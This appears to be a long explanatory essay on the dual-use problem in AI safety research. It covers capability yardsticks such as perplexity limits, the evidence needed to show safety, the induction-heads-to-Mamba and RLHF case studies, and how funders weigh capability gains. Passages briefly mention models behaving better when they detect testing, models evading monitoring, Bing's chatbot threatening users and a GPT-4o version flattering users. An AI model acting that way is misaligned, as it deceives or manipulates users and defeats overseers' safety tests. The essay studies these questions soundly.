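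Finally, the test measures only changes in the model being evaluated. Circuit tracing does not change the model, so its measured effect on both safety and capabilities is zero, even if the tool later helps one team find a dangerous behavior and another train a better product. Theoretical work may have no model to measure. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the detection of hidden backdoors, and anomaly detection because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks, although anomaly detection was the original example of the trendline test. In such areas, a reviewer has to rely on arguments about who will use the result, and should treat a missing score as unknown rather than as zero.

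### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

The trendline test needs a measure of capability that keeps working as models improve. MMLU, one of the 12 benchmarks behind the 2024 capability score, no longer works. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their results. If a safety method made one of today's best models much more capable, its MMLU score would barely rise, and the method would seem to have no capabilities externality.

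One solution is to combine many benchmarks into a single score. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not hit a ceiling the way individual benchmarks do. It resembles the 2024 capability score but is much better for comparing models from different years.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no exam questions. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally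 likely tokens each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers reduce in the first and largest stage of training on text.

In Pachocki's view, the many techniques developers use mostly harness the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. A measure of prediction, such as perplexity, should therefore track the underlying progress more closely than any list of exams. He published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors judge where the company stands, and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

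Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He had three objections to using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

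Kaplan first objects that loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that a company could evade the limit with almost no downside by adjusting its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

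In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already raised the problem of gaming. They give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Anyone who stole those methods, or a company that broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly.

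They still support the proposal. They argue that a limit that leaves out reinforcement learning, though incomplete, would slow progress somewhat, and that companies could add further limits later. Kaplan's point about incentives is the most serious challenge to this reasoning, because if companies responded by doing more of a riskier kind of training, an incomplete limit could be worse than none. Nobody yet knows how large that shift would be. Kaplan still wants companies to track loss, alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

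The dispute is about limits on whole companies, but Kaplan's first objection applies equally to screening a single project. A reviewer who measured capability by pretraining loss would rate GPT-4o and o1 nearly the same. If a new reinforcement learning method produced a gain as large as the one between those models and also improved a safety score, it would look like pure safety progress. Many safety methods act after pretraining, so this measure would miss most of their side effects on capability. It is more useful for projects that change pretraining itself, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data.

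### Why safety is harder to demonstrate than capability

Even with a perfect measure of capability, showing that a model is safe would take more evidence than showing that it is capable. One success is enough to demonstrate a capability. If a model solves an open problem in mathematics, it has shown that it can, even if its other attempts fail. But a claim that a model will never help anyone build a biological weapon covers every request that anyone might make. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes this as the difference between showing the presence of an ability and showing the absence of a hazardous behaviour.

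Passing a safety test is limited evidence that a model has no failures. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. A model that complied with 0.3% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%. If users send 10,000 such requests a day, there could still be up to about 30 failures daily. To lower this limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million refusals in a row.

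This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers look for requests that testers missed, and a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because people can use it in an effectively unlimited number of ways.

Navaie separates this problem from a second one, the difference between average and worst-case results. A team might rightly look for hazardous behaviour but report only an average. If 99 of 100 types of attack always fail and one always succeeds, the average success rate is only 1%, but an attacker who knows about the successful one will use it every time. For this reason, Navaie considers a benchmark score of 99.9% less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. AUROC is also an average, so Method B in the invented example could reach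 86% by catching nearly every harmless anomaly while missing the one kind that comes before an accident.

Other industries demand much stronger evidence. Designers of commercial aircraft, for example, aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. The standard of evidence for AI should likewise be stricter when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. But Navaie does not propose the aviation figure for AI, which lacks the long accident record and well-understood types of failure that make such a figure meaningful.

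Safety research still falls far short of this standard. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for several good practices. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is still only 28%.

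Researchers who say that their method has no capabilities externality also face the difficulty of proving an absence. Flat scores on a few benchmarks are weak support, because the method might improve abilities that the researchers did not test, or another team might get larger gains from it. A reviewer can reasonably ask the researchers to try to produce a capability gain with their own method and report how far they got, much as testers try to break a safeguard.

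Together, these difficulties can bias a reviewer against good safety work. A two-point gain on a coding benchmark is easy to measure within days, but a small reduction in the chance of a rare disaster may never appear in any score. Reviewers who count only what they can measure will see such a project's capability gains and miss its safety benefit. They will produce false positives, stopping safety work because they mistake it for capabilities work. One way to apply Navaie's principle is to ask for different amounts of evidence at different stages. A funder can support an early safety idea on little evidence, because a small grant exposes few people to harm if the idea fails. A company that relies on the same idea to justify releasing a powerful model needs far stronger evidence.

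## Two past cases: induction heads and human-feedback training

Past cases are a better guide to how other researchers will use an idea than measuring a model before and after a change, which cannot show later uses. Safety researchers have argued at length about two such cases, the 2022 interpretability finding called induction heads and RLHF, the training method used for ChatGPT.

### How an induction head works

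Most language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, lets the model copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Many small units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, these heads make the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears.

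Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token.

1. A head in an early layer gives every token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for tokens that came after "cat" and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat", which raises the probability that the model will produce "sat" next.
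4. Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps lead it to "on", then to "the", and so on.

The rule works for any tokens, even a random string that was not in the training data. Olsson and colleagues used this to define induction heads. They gave a model a random sequence twice in a row and counted a head if it attended to the earlier copy of the token that should come next and made that token more likely.

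"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Users rely on this ability when they teach a chatbot a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. In small models, switching them off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

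Later work supports part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that disabled every induction head in three models that were learning to predict artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

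Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety as their motive. In-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text, and an ability that forms suddenly in training could be dangerous. They also hoped understanding a model's internal structure would help people fix its safety problems.

### H3 and Hyena

Nine months later, a team based mainly at Stanford used the finding to design a competitor to attention. Attention is slow on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows as the square of the number of tokens, from about a million steps for 1,000 tokens to ten billion for 100,000.

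State space models avoid these comparisons by carrying a fixed-size memory through the text. In the basic version, xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ and yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ, where uᵢ is the input from token i, xᵢ is the memory after that token, and yᵢ is the output. Training on a text of n tokens takes on the order of n log n steps, or roughly 1.7 million for 100,000 tokens. The real saving is smaller than these counts suggest because the steps take different amounts of computation. But state space models were worse than transformers at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

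Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the view that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears in the middle of a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must name the letter that followed it the first time. In the recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". Existing state space models did badly on both. The team concluded that these models could not reliably remember the token that followed a particular event or compare tokens across a text, and designed a layer, H3, to do both.

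On the recall task, one component of H3 keeps the last few tokens, so the layer can detect that "2" came right after "a". Multiplying two signals then gates "2" into a second component, which holds it for the rest of the text. Another multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. The first step is much like that of an induction head, which also depends on a record of the preceding token.

The task scores in the table are percentages of correct answers by two-layer models. The perplexities, where lower is better, come from models with about 125 million parameters trained on web text.

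| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 nearly matched the transformer's performance, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers exceeded it. Hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast. Some of the efficiency came from a new algorithm for running the calculations on graphics chips, which was not based on interpretability research.

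Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 two months later in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They cited Olsson and colleagues as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity when it processes language, and they used induction and recall tasks to work out which properties of attention a more efficient design should keep. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. The Hyena operation ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of about 64,000.

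### Whether the gain lasted

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an AI safety forum, presents H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post quotes the Hyena team's acknowledgement that their work "would not have been possible without" research on how transformers function, including the induction-heads paper. Its author did not expect either design to become the state of the art or to bring advanced AI much closer, but still came to take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

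Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had already co-written publication advice prompted partly by H3, replied that the case should not change anyone's mind much. Other capabilities papers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew, none had produced a real advance, let alone one that held up in larger models. Attempts to build extra structure into neural networks usually do worse than simple methods with more computing power. But he granted that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect, so a run of failures is only weak reassurance.

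One descendant of H3, the state space model introduced in *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), has lasted. In H3, the matrices A, B and C are the same for every token, so the model stores an important name and a filler word in the same way. Mamba calculates B, C and the size of each update from the current token, so it can store the name and skip the filler. Gu and Dao say they based this mechanism on intuition from two artificial tasks, one of which was the induction task. They also simplified H3's design to make Mamba's basic block. Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba.

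The chip company NVIDIA now uses Mamba in large models. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of mixture-of-experts layers (which use only part of the network for each token) and layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, with a few attention layers. The largest model has 550 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that this model matches the accuracy of three other leading open models while generating text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. Mamba is only one reason for this speed, as the model also stores its numbers in a compact format and predicts several tokens at once. NVIDIA released another generation of hybrid models in October, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

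Hybrid designs, which mix different kinds of layer, are spreading beyond NVIDIA. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found growing use of hybrids. They also compared 11 of the best open models and found that attention's ability to look up individual earlier tokens remains important. They could cover only published designs, so it is unclear how far the strongest closed models have also adopted hybrids.

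Lawrence Chan's statement that no such advance had persisted is therefore out of date, at least for open models. It is much harder to say how much of the advance came from induction heads. In the H3 experiments, Gated State Spaces almost completely failed the induction task, but with two attention layers added it reached a perplexity of 19.8, compared with 19.6 for the H3 hybrid. H3's design lowered perplexity by three points when used alone but by only 0.2 in a hybrid, presumably because the attention layers already provided the missing recall. The designs that succeeded commercially are hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) similarly finds that in recent hybrids, attention does the retrieval and the less compute-intensive layers help determine what it searches for.

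The induction-heads paper probably contributed more as a source of tests than as a design. The H3 team also had another test, a recall task from earlier work, on which the older state space models were also visibly weaker than attention. Linear attention, another alternative that uses less compute and a fixed memory, dates from 2020, and hybrids now use it too. Efficient hybrids would probably exist without the induction-heads paper, though they might have arrived a little later, and nobody has a good estimate of the delay.

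### Activation additions

A commenter on the *Case Study* thought that interpretability had produced far more attempts at capability gains than at new safety methods. The one exception the commenter knew of was activation additions. For example, researchers can run a model on a friendly sentence and a hostile one, and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each. Subtracting the hostile sentence's activations from the friendly sentence's gives a vector that roughly represents friendliness. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated question should make the answer friendlier, without retraining.

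The commenter attributed the difference between the two cases to the aims of the research. Anthropic's team had explored transformers in general, while the developers of activation additions had wanted to understand a model's values. If capability gains are easier to find than safety gains, general exploration will mostly turn up capability gains. On this view, a funder should prefer interpretability projects whose success would mainly help safety.

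Others in the discussion were not convinced. One commenter pointed to inference-time intervention, a very similar technique that another group developed independently at about the same time, and recalled that it grew out of exploratory research on a model that had learned the board game Othello. Another commenter argued that targeted research solves known problems faster, but broad research is more likely to uncover problems nobody knew to look for.

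Two or three examples can't settle this disagreement. Activation additions are an imperfect example of a pure safety method, because a company could use the same procedure to make a product more persuasive or more concise. The case is still useful, because someone who collects only stories like H3 will overestimate how often interpretability helps capabilities without helping safety.

### How RLHF works and where it came from

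A language model trained only to predict text is awkward to use. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the Internet. RLHF makes such a model answer the way people want. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers written by people. This step is ordinary supervised learning.
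2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the better one from each pair.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
4. The first model writes many new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

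Human-feedback training came largely out of safety research. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, gives its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015, and his team at OpenAI published its first results in 2017. Colleagues then applied it to language models, finishing a first project by 2019. Others at OpenAI later turned it into a product.

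Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected it to fail when people could no longer judge an AI's work. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study these failures and try remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical.

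### The dispute over RLHF's net effect

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and quickly became popular, which made the side effects of RLHF an urgent question. Christiano defended his work on RLHF early the next year. He argued that more ambitious safety methods need the same ingredients, and that researchers learn more about RLHF's weaknesses by building it than by speculating. He thought RLHF had little commercial importance because training on good example conversations works nearly as well. He expected it to matter more as models improved, but he also thought other people would become more likely to develop it.

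He also opposed slowing AI down by keeping it awkward to use, because people would underestimate what models could do and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. He compared the idea to opposing a simpler tax system to keep taxes unpopular. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

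Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted far less public attention, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. Anthropic was the only other laboratory to build its own RLHF system in the year and a half or more between the two releases, and its staff included many of the same people.

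Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was free and conversational, and that the underlying model was already much better than GPT-3. He cited comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, which found a real but modest difference between the one trained with supervised learning and the one trained with RLHF. He added that John Schulman, the head of the team behind ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done something equally good anyway. Habryka did not accept Schulman as independent evidence, because Schulman was also motivated by safety.

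A possible test came in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted users. Habryka relied on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that supervised training could not produce a commercially viable chatbot. If the guess was right, Bing's behavior is decent evidence against Christiano's claim that the alternatives to RLHF were nearly as good. The comparisons Christiano cited measured performance on ordinary tasks, but a company also has to worry about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. However, Bing was one hurried release, and it differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as having access to web search.

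The two men narrowed their disagreement. Habryka had been counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised a total of that size by 2–5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI 1–4 weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go to unusually ambitious AI projects. So they roughly agreed on the amount of money, but their estimates of the time still differed by a factor of between 2 and 16. Both estimates are for the whole release, and Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

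Hendrycks and Woodside raise another problem, which does not depend on ChatGPT. People prefer smarter models, especially when asked how useful a model is. If one summary of a report is polite but misses the main finding and another gets it right, most raters will choose the second. The reward model then learns to reward skill at summarising as well as politeness, and training improves both. They therefore think that learning people's preferences about tasks often fails to separate safety from capability, and they recommend training models on ethical values instead.

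Their objection is a sound warning about measurement. It is less convincing as an estimate of harm, because RLHF can only reward abilities that show up in the model's answers, and much of that ability came from earlier training.

### RLHF after the growth of reinforcement learning

The 2023 debate was mainly about products and investment. Since then, reinforcement learning has become a major source of capability, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Anthropic's measurements illustrates. Much of this newer training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's code passes its tests or its answer to a math problem is correct, so no human has to rate the attempt. NVIDIA used this method for Nemotron 3 Ultra across reasoning, coding, safety and chat tasks. It also released the reward model it used for RLHF, so human preferences still play a part in training.

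Critics of RLHF could argue that it made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards easier to develop. Christiano's colleagues had to build a lot of infrastructure to apply reinforcement learning to language models, and companies gained years of experience with it before they turned to verifiable rewards. If that experience saved them time, the externality was larger than either side assumed in 2023. On the other hand, reinforcement learning was a large research field long before RLHF, and automatic checking is an obvious source of rewards for anyone who wants a model to write better code. Capabilities teams had strong reasons to try training on such rewards once their models were good enough.

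The critics were probably right that reinforcement learning would matter a great deal, but Christiano could still be right that others would have adopted it. He recalls that most researchers once considered human feedback impractical, which suggests that safety researchers made the method available sooner than it would have been otherwise. By the time of ChatGPT, that lead may have shrunk to months.

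The safety benefits have also been slower than Christiano hoped. He had expected methods based on debate, and on splitting tasks into parts, to give interesting results with fairly small models, but later judged that the models had to be about 100 times larger than he had thought. He regards this as the best argument against the value of the early work, since researchers could have waited for larger models and spent the time on something else. RLHF did usefully make models follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. But a reviewer who approved the project in 2017 for what it would make possible would have waited much longer than planned.

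### Tracing influence after the fact

Both cases are well documented. Citations link induction heads to H3 and H3 to Mamba, and Christiano has described who worked on RLHF and when. We can tell from these records that the research had an influence, but not what would have happened without it.

The best available evidence on that question is independent invention. Habryka told Christiano that he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at other organisations with no close connection to Christiano's. Similarly, if a group that had never read the 2022 induction heads paper had diagnosed the weakness of state space models in the same year, the paper's effect would have been small. Such evidence is rare because once someone publishes an idea, other researchers have a reason to cite it instead of finding it themselves.

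Waiting for results also takes a long time. The first capabilities paper to build on induction heads appeared within nine months, but NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model came more than four years after the finding. A funder who checked after one year would have found only small research models, and might reasonably have agreed with Lawrence Chan that nothing had come of it. By the time the effect was visible, many other ideas had gone into the same models.

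A reviewer in early 2022 could still have foreseen the type of effect. The paper explained how attention recalls earlier text, so researchers trying to replace attention were an obvious audience. The size of the effect was much harder to predict, and there is still no agreed figure, so reviewers should probably give a wide range rather than a single estimate.

Some academics now want to use interpretability to improve models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford lists H3 among the field's successes and asks his colleagues for more concrete improvements to models. He also wants them to "diversify away from AI safety", where he has seen no comparable success. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training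 and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find the cause. If researchers follow his advice, more interpretability proposals will state capability gains as a goal, and reviewers can ask applicants how large they expect those gains to be.

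## Deciding how much capability gain to accept

Once reviewers have listed a project's effects and estimated their size, they still have to decide how much capability gain to accept, and they have three main options. Under a strict standard, they reject any project that measurably improves general capabilities. Under a net-benefit standard, they accept such a gain if the project contributes more to safety than to capabilities. Under a threshold standard, they ignore small or indirect gains and object only to large or deliberate ones.

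The invented anomaly detectors from the trendline example show how the three standards differ. Method B improved anomaly detection without changing accuracy, so it passes all three. Method C beat the trend by 3.3 points but also raised accuracy by four points. A strict reviewer would reject it, and a net-benefit reviewer would have to decide how much each kind of point is worth. A threshold reviewer would probably approve it, because four points of accuracy in a photo classifier hardly affect the most advanced AI systems.

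### The exchange between Hendrycks and Christiano

Hendrycks and Christiano argued about the strict bar in forum comments in 2023. Christiano thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, with RLHF and robustness as his main examples. He thought the field would be giving up realistic approaches to safety just to delay AI adoption slightly, and that the loss would far outweigh the benefit.

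Hendrycks replied that many safety topics have no such side effect, including transparency (roughly, interpretability), the detection of hidden backdoors, anomaly detection, honesty and most research on adversarial robustness. If researchers can choose from so many such topics, a strict bar would do little to hold back safety research. He agreed that the underlying aim is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but he did not trust researchers to judge that balance case by case, because they are uncertain about the effects, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to make models more powerful and then find reasons why this was good for safety. A rule against measurable capability gains is easier for a large field to follow and for outsiders to check.

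Hendrycks made the same point more sharply a few months later in the comments on *Request* (2023), a post by the safety researcher Nate Soares asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities. He wrote that poor reasoning on the subject had let researchers get away with "trust me I'm making the right utility calculations", which he called a very unreliable standard of evidence in deep learning.

Christiano doubted that work on the listed topics would avoid advancing capabilities. He argued that companies hesitate to release systems that fail unpredictably or confidently state falsehoods, so work on robustness or honesty makes products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability. He added that adversarial robustness usually reduces accuracy, but if it ever became the best way to raise accuracy, many capabilities researchers would work on it and safety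 researchers should move to something else.

That answer is partly right, but the list is now out of date in one respect. Hendrycks could not name a leading model that owed an improvement to interpretability. NVIDIA's Nemotron models now come close to being an example, through a line of work that runs from induction heads to H3 to Mamba. The strict bar works best against gains that appear in a project's own results, so it would not have stopped this work. The induction-heads paper did not improve any model, so a reviewer looking for a measurable gain would have approved it, while the same reviewer would have rejected RLHF at once.

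Christiano also objected to treating the balance as a ratio. Suppose that, for the same labour, one project yields one unit of safety and no capabilities, and another yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities. The first has an infinitely better ratio, but he preferred the second. He would score a project as its safety progress minus X times its acceleration of AI, where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. The second project scores higher if X is below nine.

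*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, defends the other measure, the ratio. It describes RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and criticises it for providing too little of the alignment that would matter with a superintelligence relative to how much it accelerates capabilities. Which formula to use depends on what is scarce. A funder with too few good researchers should use Christiano's difference, because it gets the most out of each researcher. A funder who will accept only a fixed total of capability gains should rank projects by ratio, which yields the most safety within that total.

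The post also gives a reason to take Hendrycks's worry about self-deception seriously. It predicts that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something "just barely good enough" to describe favourably to their acquaintances. People with many ideas should do better than people attached to one idea, because they can drop the bad ones.

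### Deliberate and accidental gains

The two men were closer on deliberate capabilities work. Christiano had much more sympathy for restraint when a laboratory builds larger models to study their safety problems sooner. The capability gain is bigger there because it is the direct aim, and the safety work could wait until such models exist anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, takes a similar position. It accepts that speeding up AI might sometimes be necessary, but says that justifying it requires much stronger evidence and more extreme circumstances than people commonly assume.

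Soares made the same distinction. His request covered people who push the frontier directly and for its own sake, and he exempted alignment researchers who do so as an occasional, regretted side effect. One commenter complained that this excuses everyone, since nobody who reads the post will think of themselves as the villain. Another pointed out that many people openly regard faster progress as a benefit and so could not claim the exemption. Both have a point, because the distinction works well for a team training the next large model but badly for a team that can describe the same experiment as either capabilities work or alignment work with a side effect.

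A threshold based on the cost of a training run leaves less room for argument, because a grant-maker can read the cost off a budget. In a 2023 survey, Oliver Habryka said he would probably support a funding round for measuring AI abilities if it paid for training runs below about $1 million, but not if it paid $5 million to train frontier language models on a large variety of games. Cost is still a crude proxy for capability gain, because a cheap project can also produce an influential idea.

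Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, ran the survey and described the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). (RFPs are requests for proposals.) She expected better measurements to bring superhuman AI sooner, but judged that the benefits outweighed this. However, when many people can each start a risky project, the most optimistic of them may start it even if most of the others think it harmful, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. So she asked 47 experienced people who worked on existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven had felt torn at first.

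This is good evidence that Cotra was not an outlier, but weaker evidence that the benefits were larger, because the respondents gave overall impressions and she had chosen whom to ask. Soares, one of the four without a view, would have felt better about the project if he had expected it to help more. He feared that the tests would miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security.

### A calculation with invented numbers

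Christiano complained that he had not seen reasonable estimates to support so much concern about capability gains. The simple estimate below uses only invented numbers, but it shows what the disagreement is about. A "safety month" is the progress the whole safety field makes in a month, and a "capabilities month" means that powerful AI arrives a month sooner.

| Possible effect of the project | Chance | Size | Counterfactual share | Expected effect |
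|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advance | 20% | 1 month | 100% | 0.2 safety months |
| Small capabilities advance | 5% | 1 month | 30% | 0.015 capabilities months |
| Large capabilities advance | 1% | 12 months | 50% | 0.06 capabilities months |

Counting only the first two rows, the project's expected effect is to advance safety by 0.2 months and capabilities by 0.015 months. The ratio is about 13, so the project is worth doing unless one month of capabilities progress does more harm than about 13 months of safety progress do good. Including the third row raises the expected capabilities advance to 0.075 months and lowers the break-even ratio to about 2.7.

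If powerful AI arrives a month sooner, safety researchers lose a month of work, which suggests requiring about one month of safety progress for each month of capabilities progress. The requirement should be higher if the lost month would have been unusually productive, or if laws and treaties also need the time. The project passes if the requirement is one or two months of safety progress, but fails if it is five.

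The result is sensitive to details that are easy to overlook. The table counts the whole safety advance as counterfactual, which makes the project look better. If other researchers would have supplied half of it anyway, the break-even value drops from 2.7 to 1.3. On the other hand, the table allows for a rare breakthrough in capabilities but not in safety. Adding a 1% chance of a 12-month safety advance would raise the break-even value from 2.7 to 4.3.

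### Why rare large effects dominate

The large advance has only a 1% chance of happening, yet it accounts for 80% of the project's expected effect on capabilities. Distributions like this, where a few extreme outcomes make up most of the total, have heavy tails. A reviewer who looks only at the most likely outcome will conclude that the project does nothing for capabilities, which will usually be right but leaves out most of the expected effect.

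For the same reason, a clean record offers little reassurance. Suppose a funder has supported 50 projects of this kind and none has led to a large capabilities advance. If the true chance were 1% per project, this would happen about 61% of the time. The record is also compatible with a chance of about 6% per project. In that case, the break-even value would be only about 0.5, and the funder would have been doing harm on almost any view of what a month is worth. In practice, the record would be even weaker evidence, because large effects can take years to appear.

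*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), by the safety researcher Charlie Steiner, suggests where to look for the tail. Steiner worries more about alignment research that unlocks an entirely new ability than about research that makes existing products 5% better. He recommends drawing the part of the "tech tree" that a result might affect (the later technologies that depend on it) and asking who else would want to use the result and for what. This method suits the case of induction heads better than a benchmark comparison would.

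### Strength in numbers

Far more people work on capabilities than on safety. This lowers the counterfactual share, but it also means a published idea reaches more people who can exploit it. If a wide readership raised the chance of the large advance from 1% to 3%, the break-even point would fall from 2.7 to about 1.

Christiano put most weight on the first effect. He guessed that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and computing power is limited. If 10% of all researchers worked on safety without concern for side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, that would bring progress forward by about five weeks, in exchange for everything the safety field produces in that time. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes a general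 version of his argument, in which one multiplies safety researchers' share of the field by the acceleration they cause relative to people working directly on capabilities.

Steiner thinks such averages are too coarse. He puts the ratio at very roughly 300,000 AI workers to 300 alignment researchers. But a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that year's robustness work there. Many of those papers concern present-day applications, while alignment researchers pick problems that matter for much more powerful systems. Steiner guesses that a safety project is effectively one of about ten comparable projects.

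Steiner's figure is a guess, as he admits, and so is Christiano's. Christiano estimates the average effect of a whole field, while Steiner estimates the influence of a well-chosen project in a small area. A funder with a broad portfolio can reasonably start from Christiano's figure, then look harder at the few projects where the applicants are years ahead of everyone else.

### The cost of excess caution

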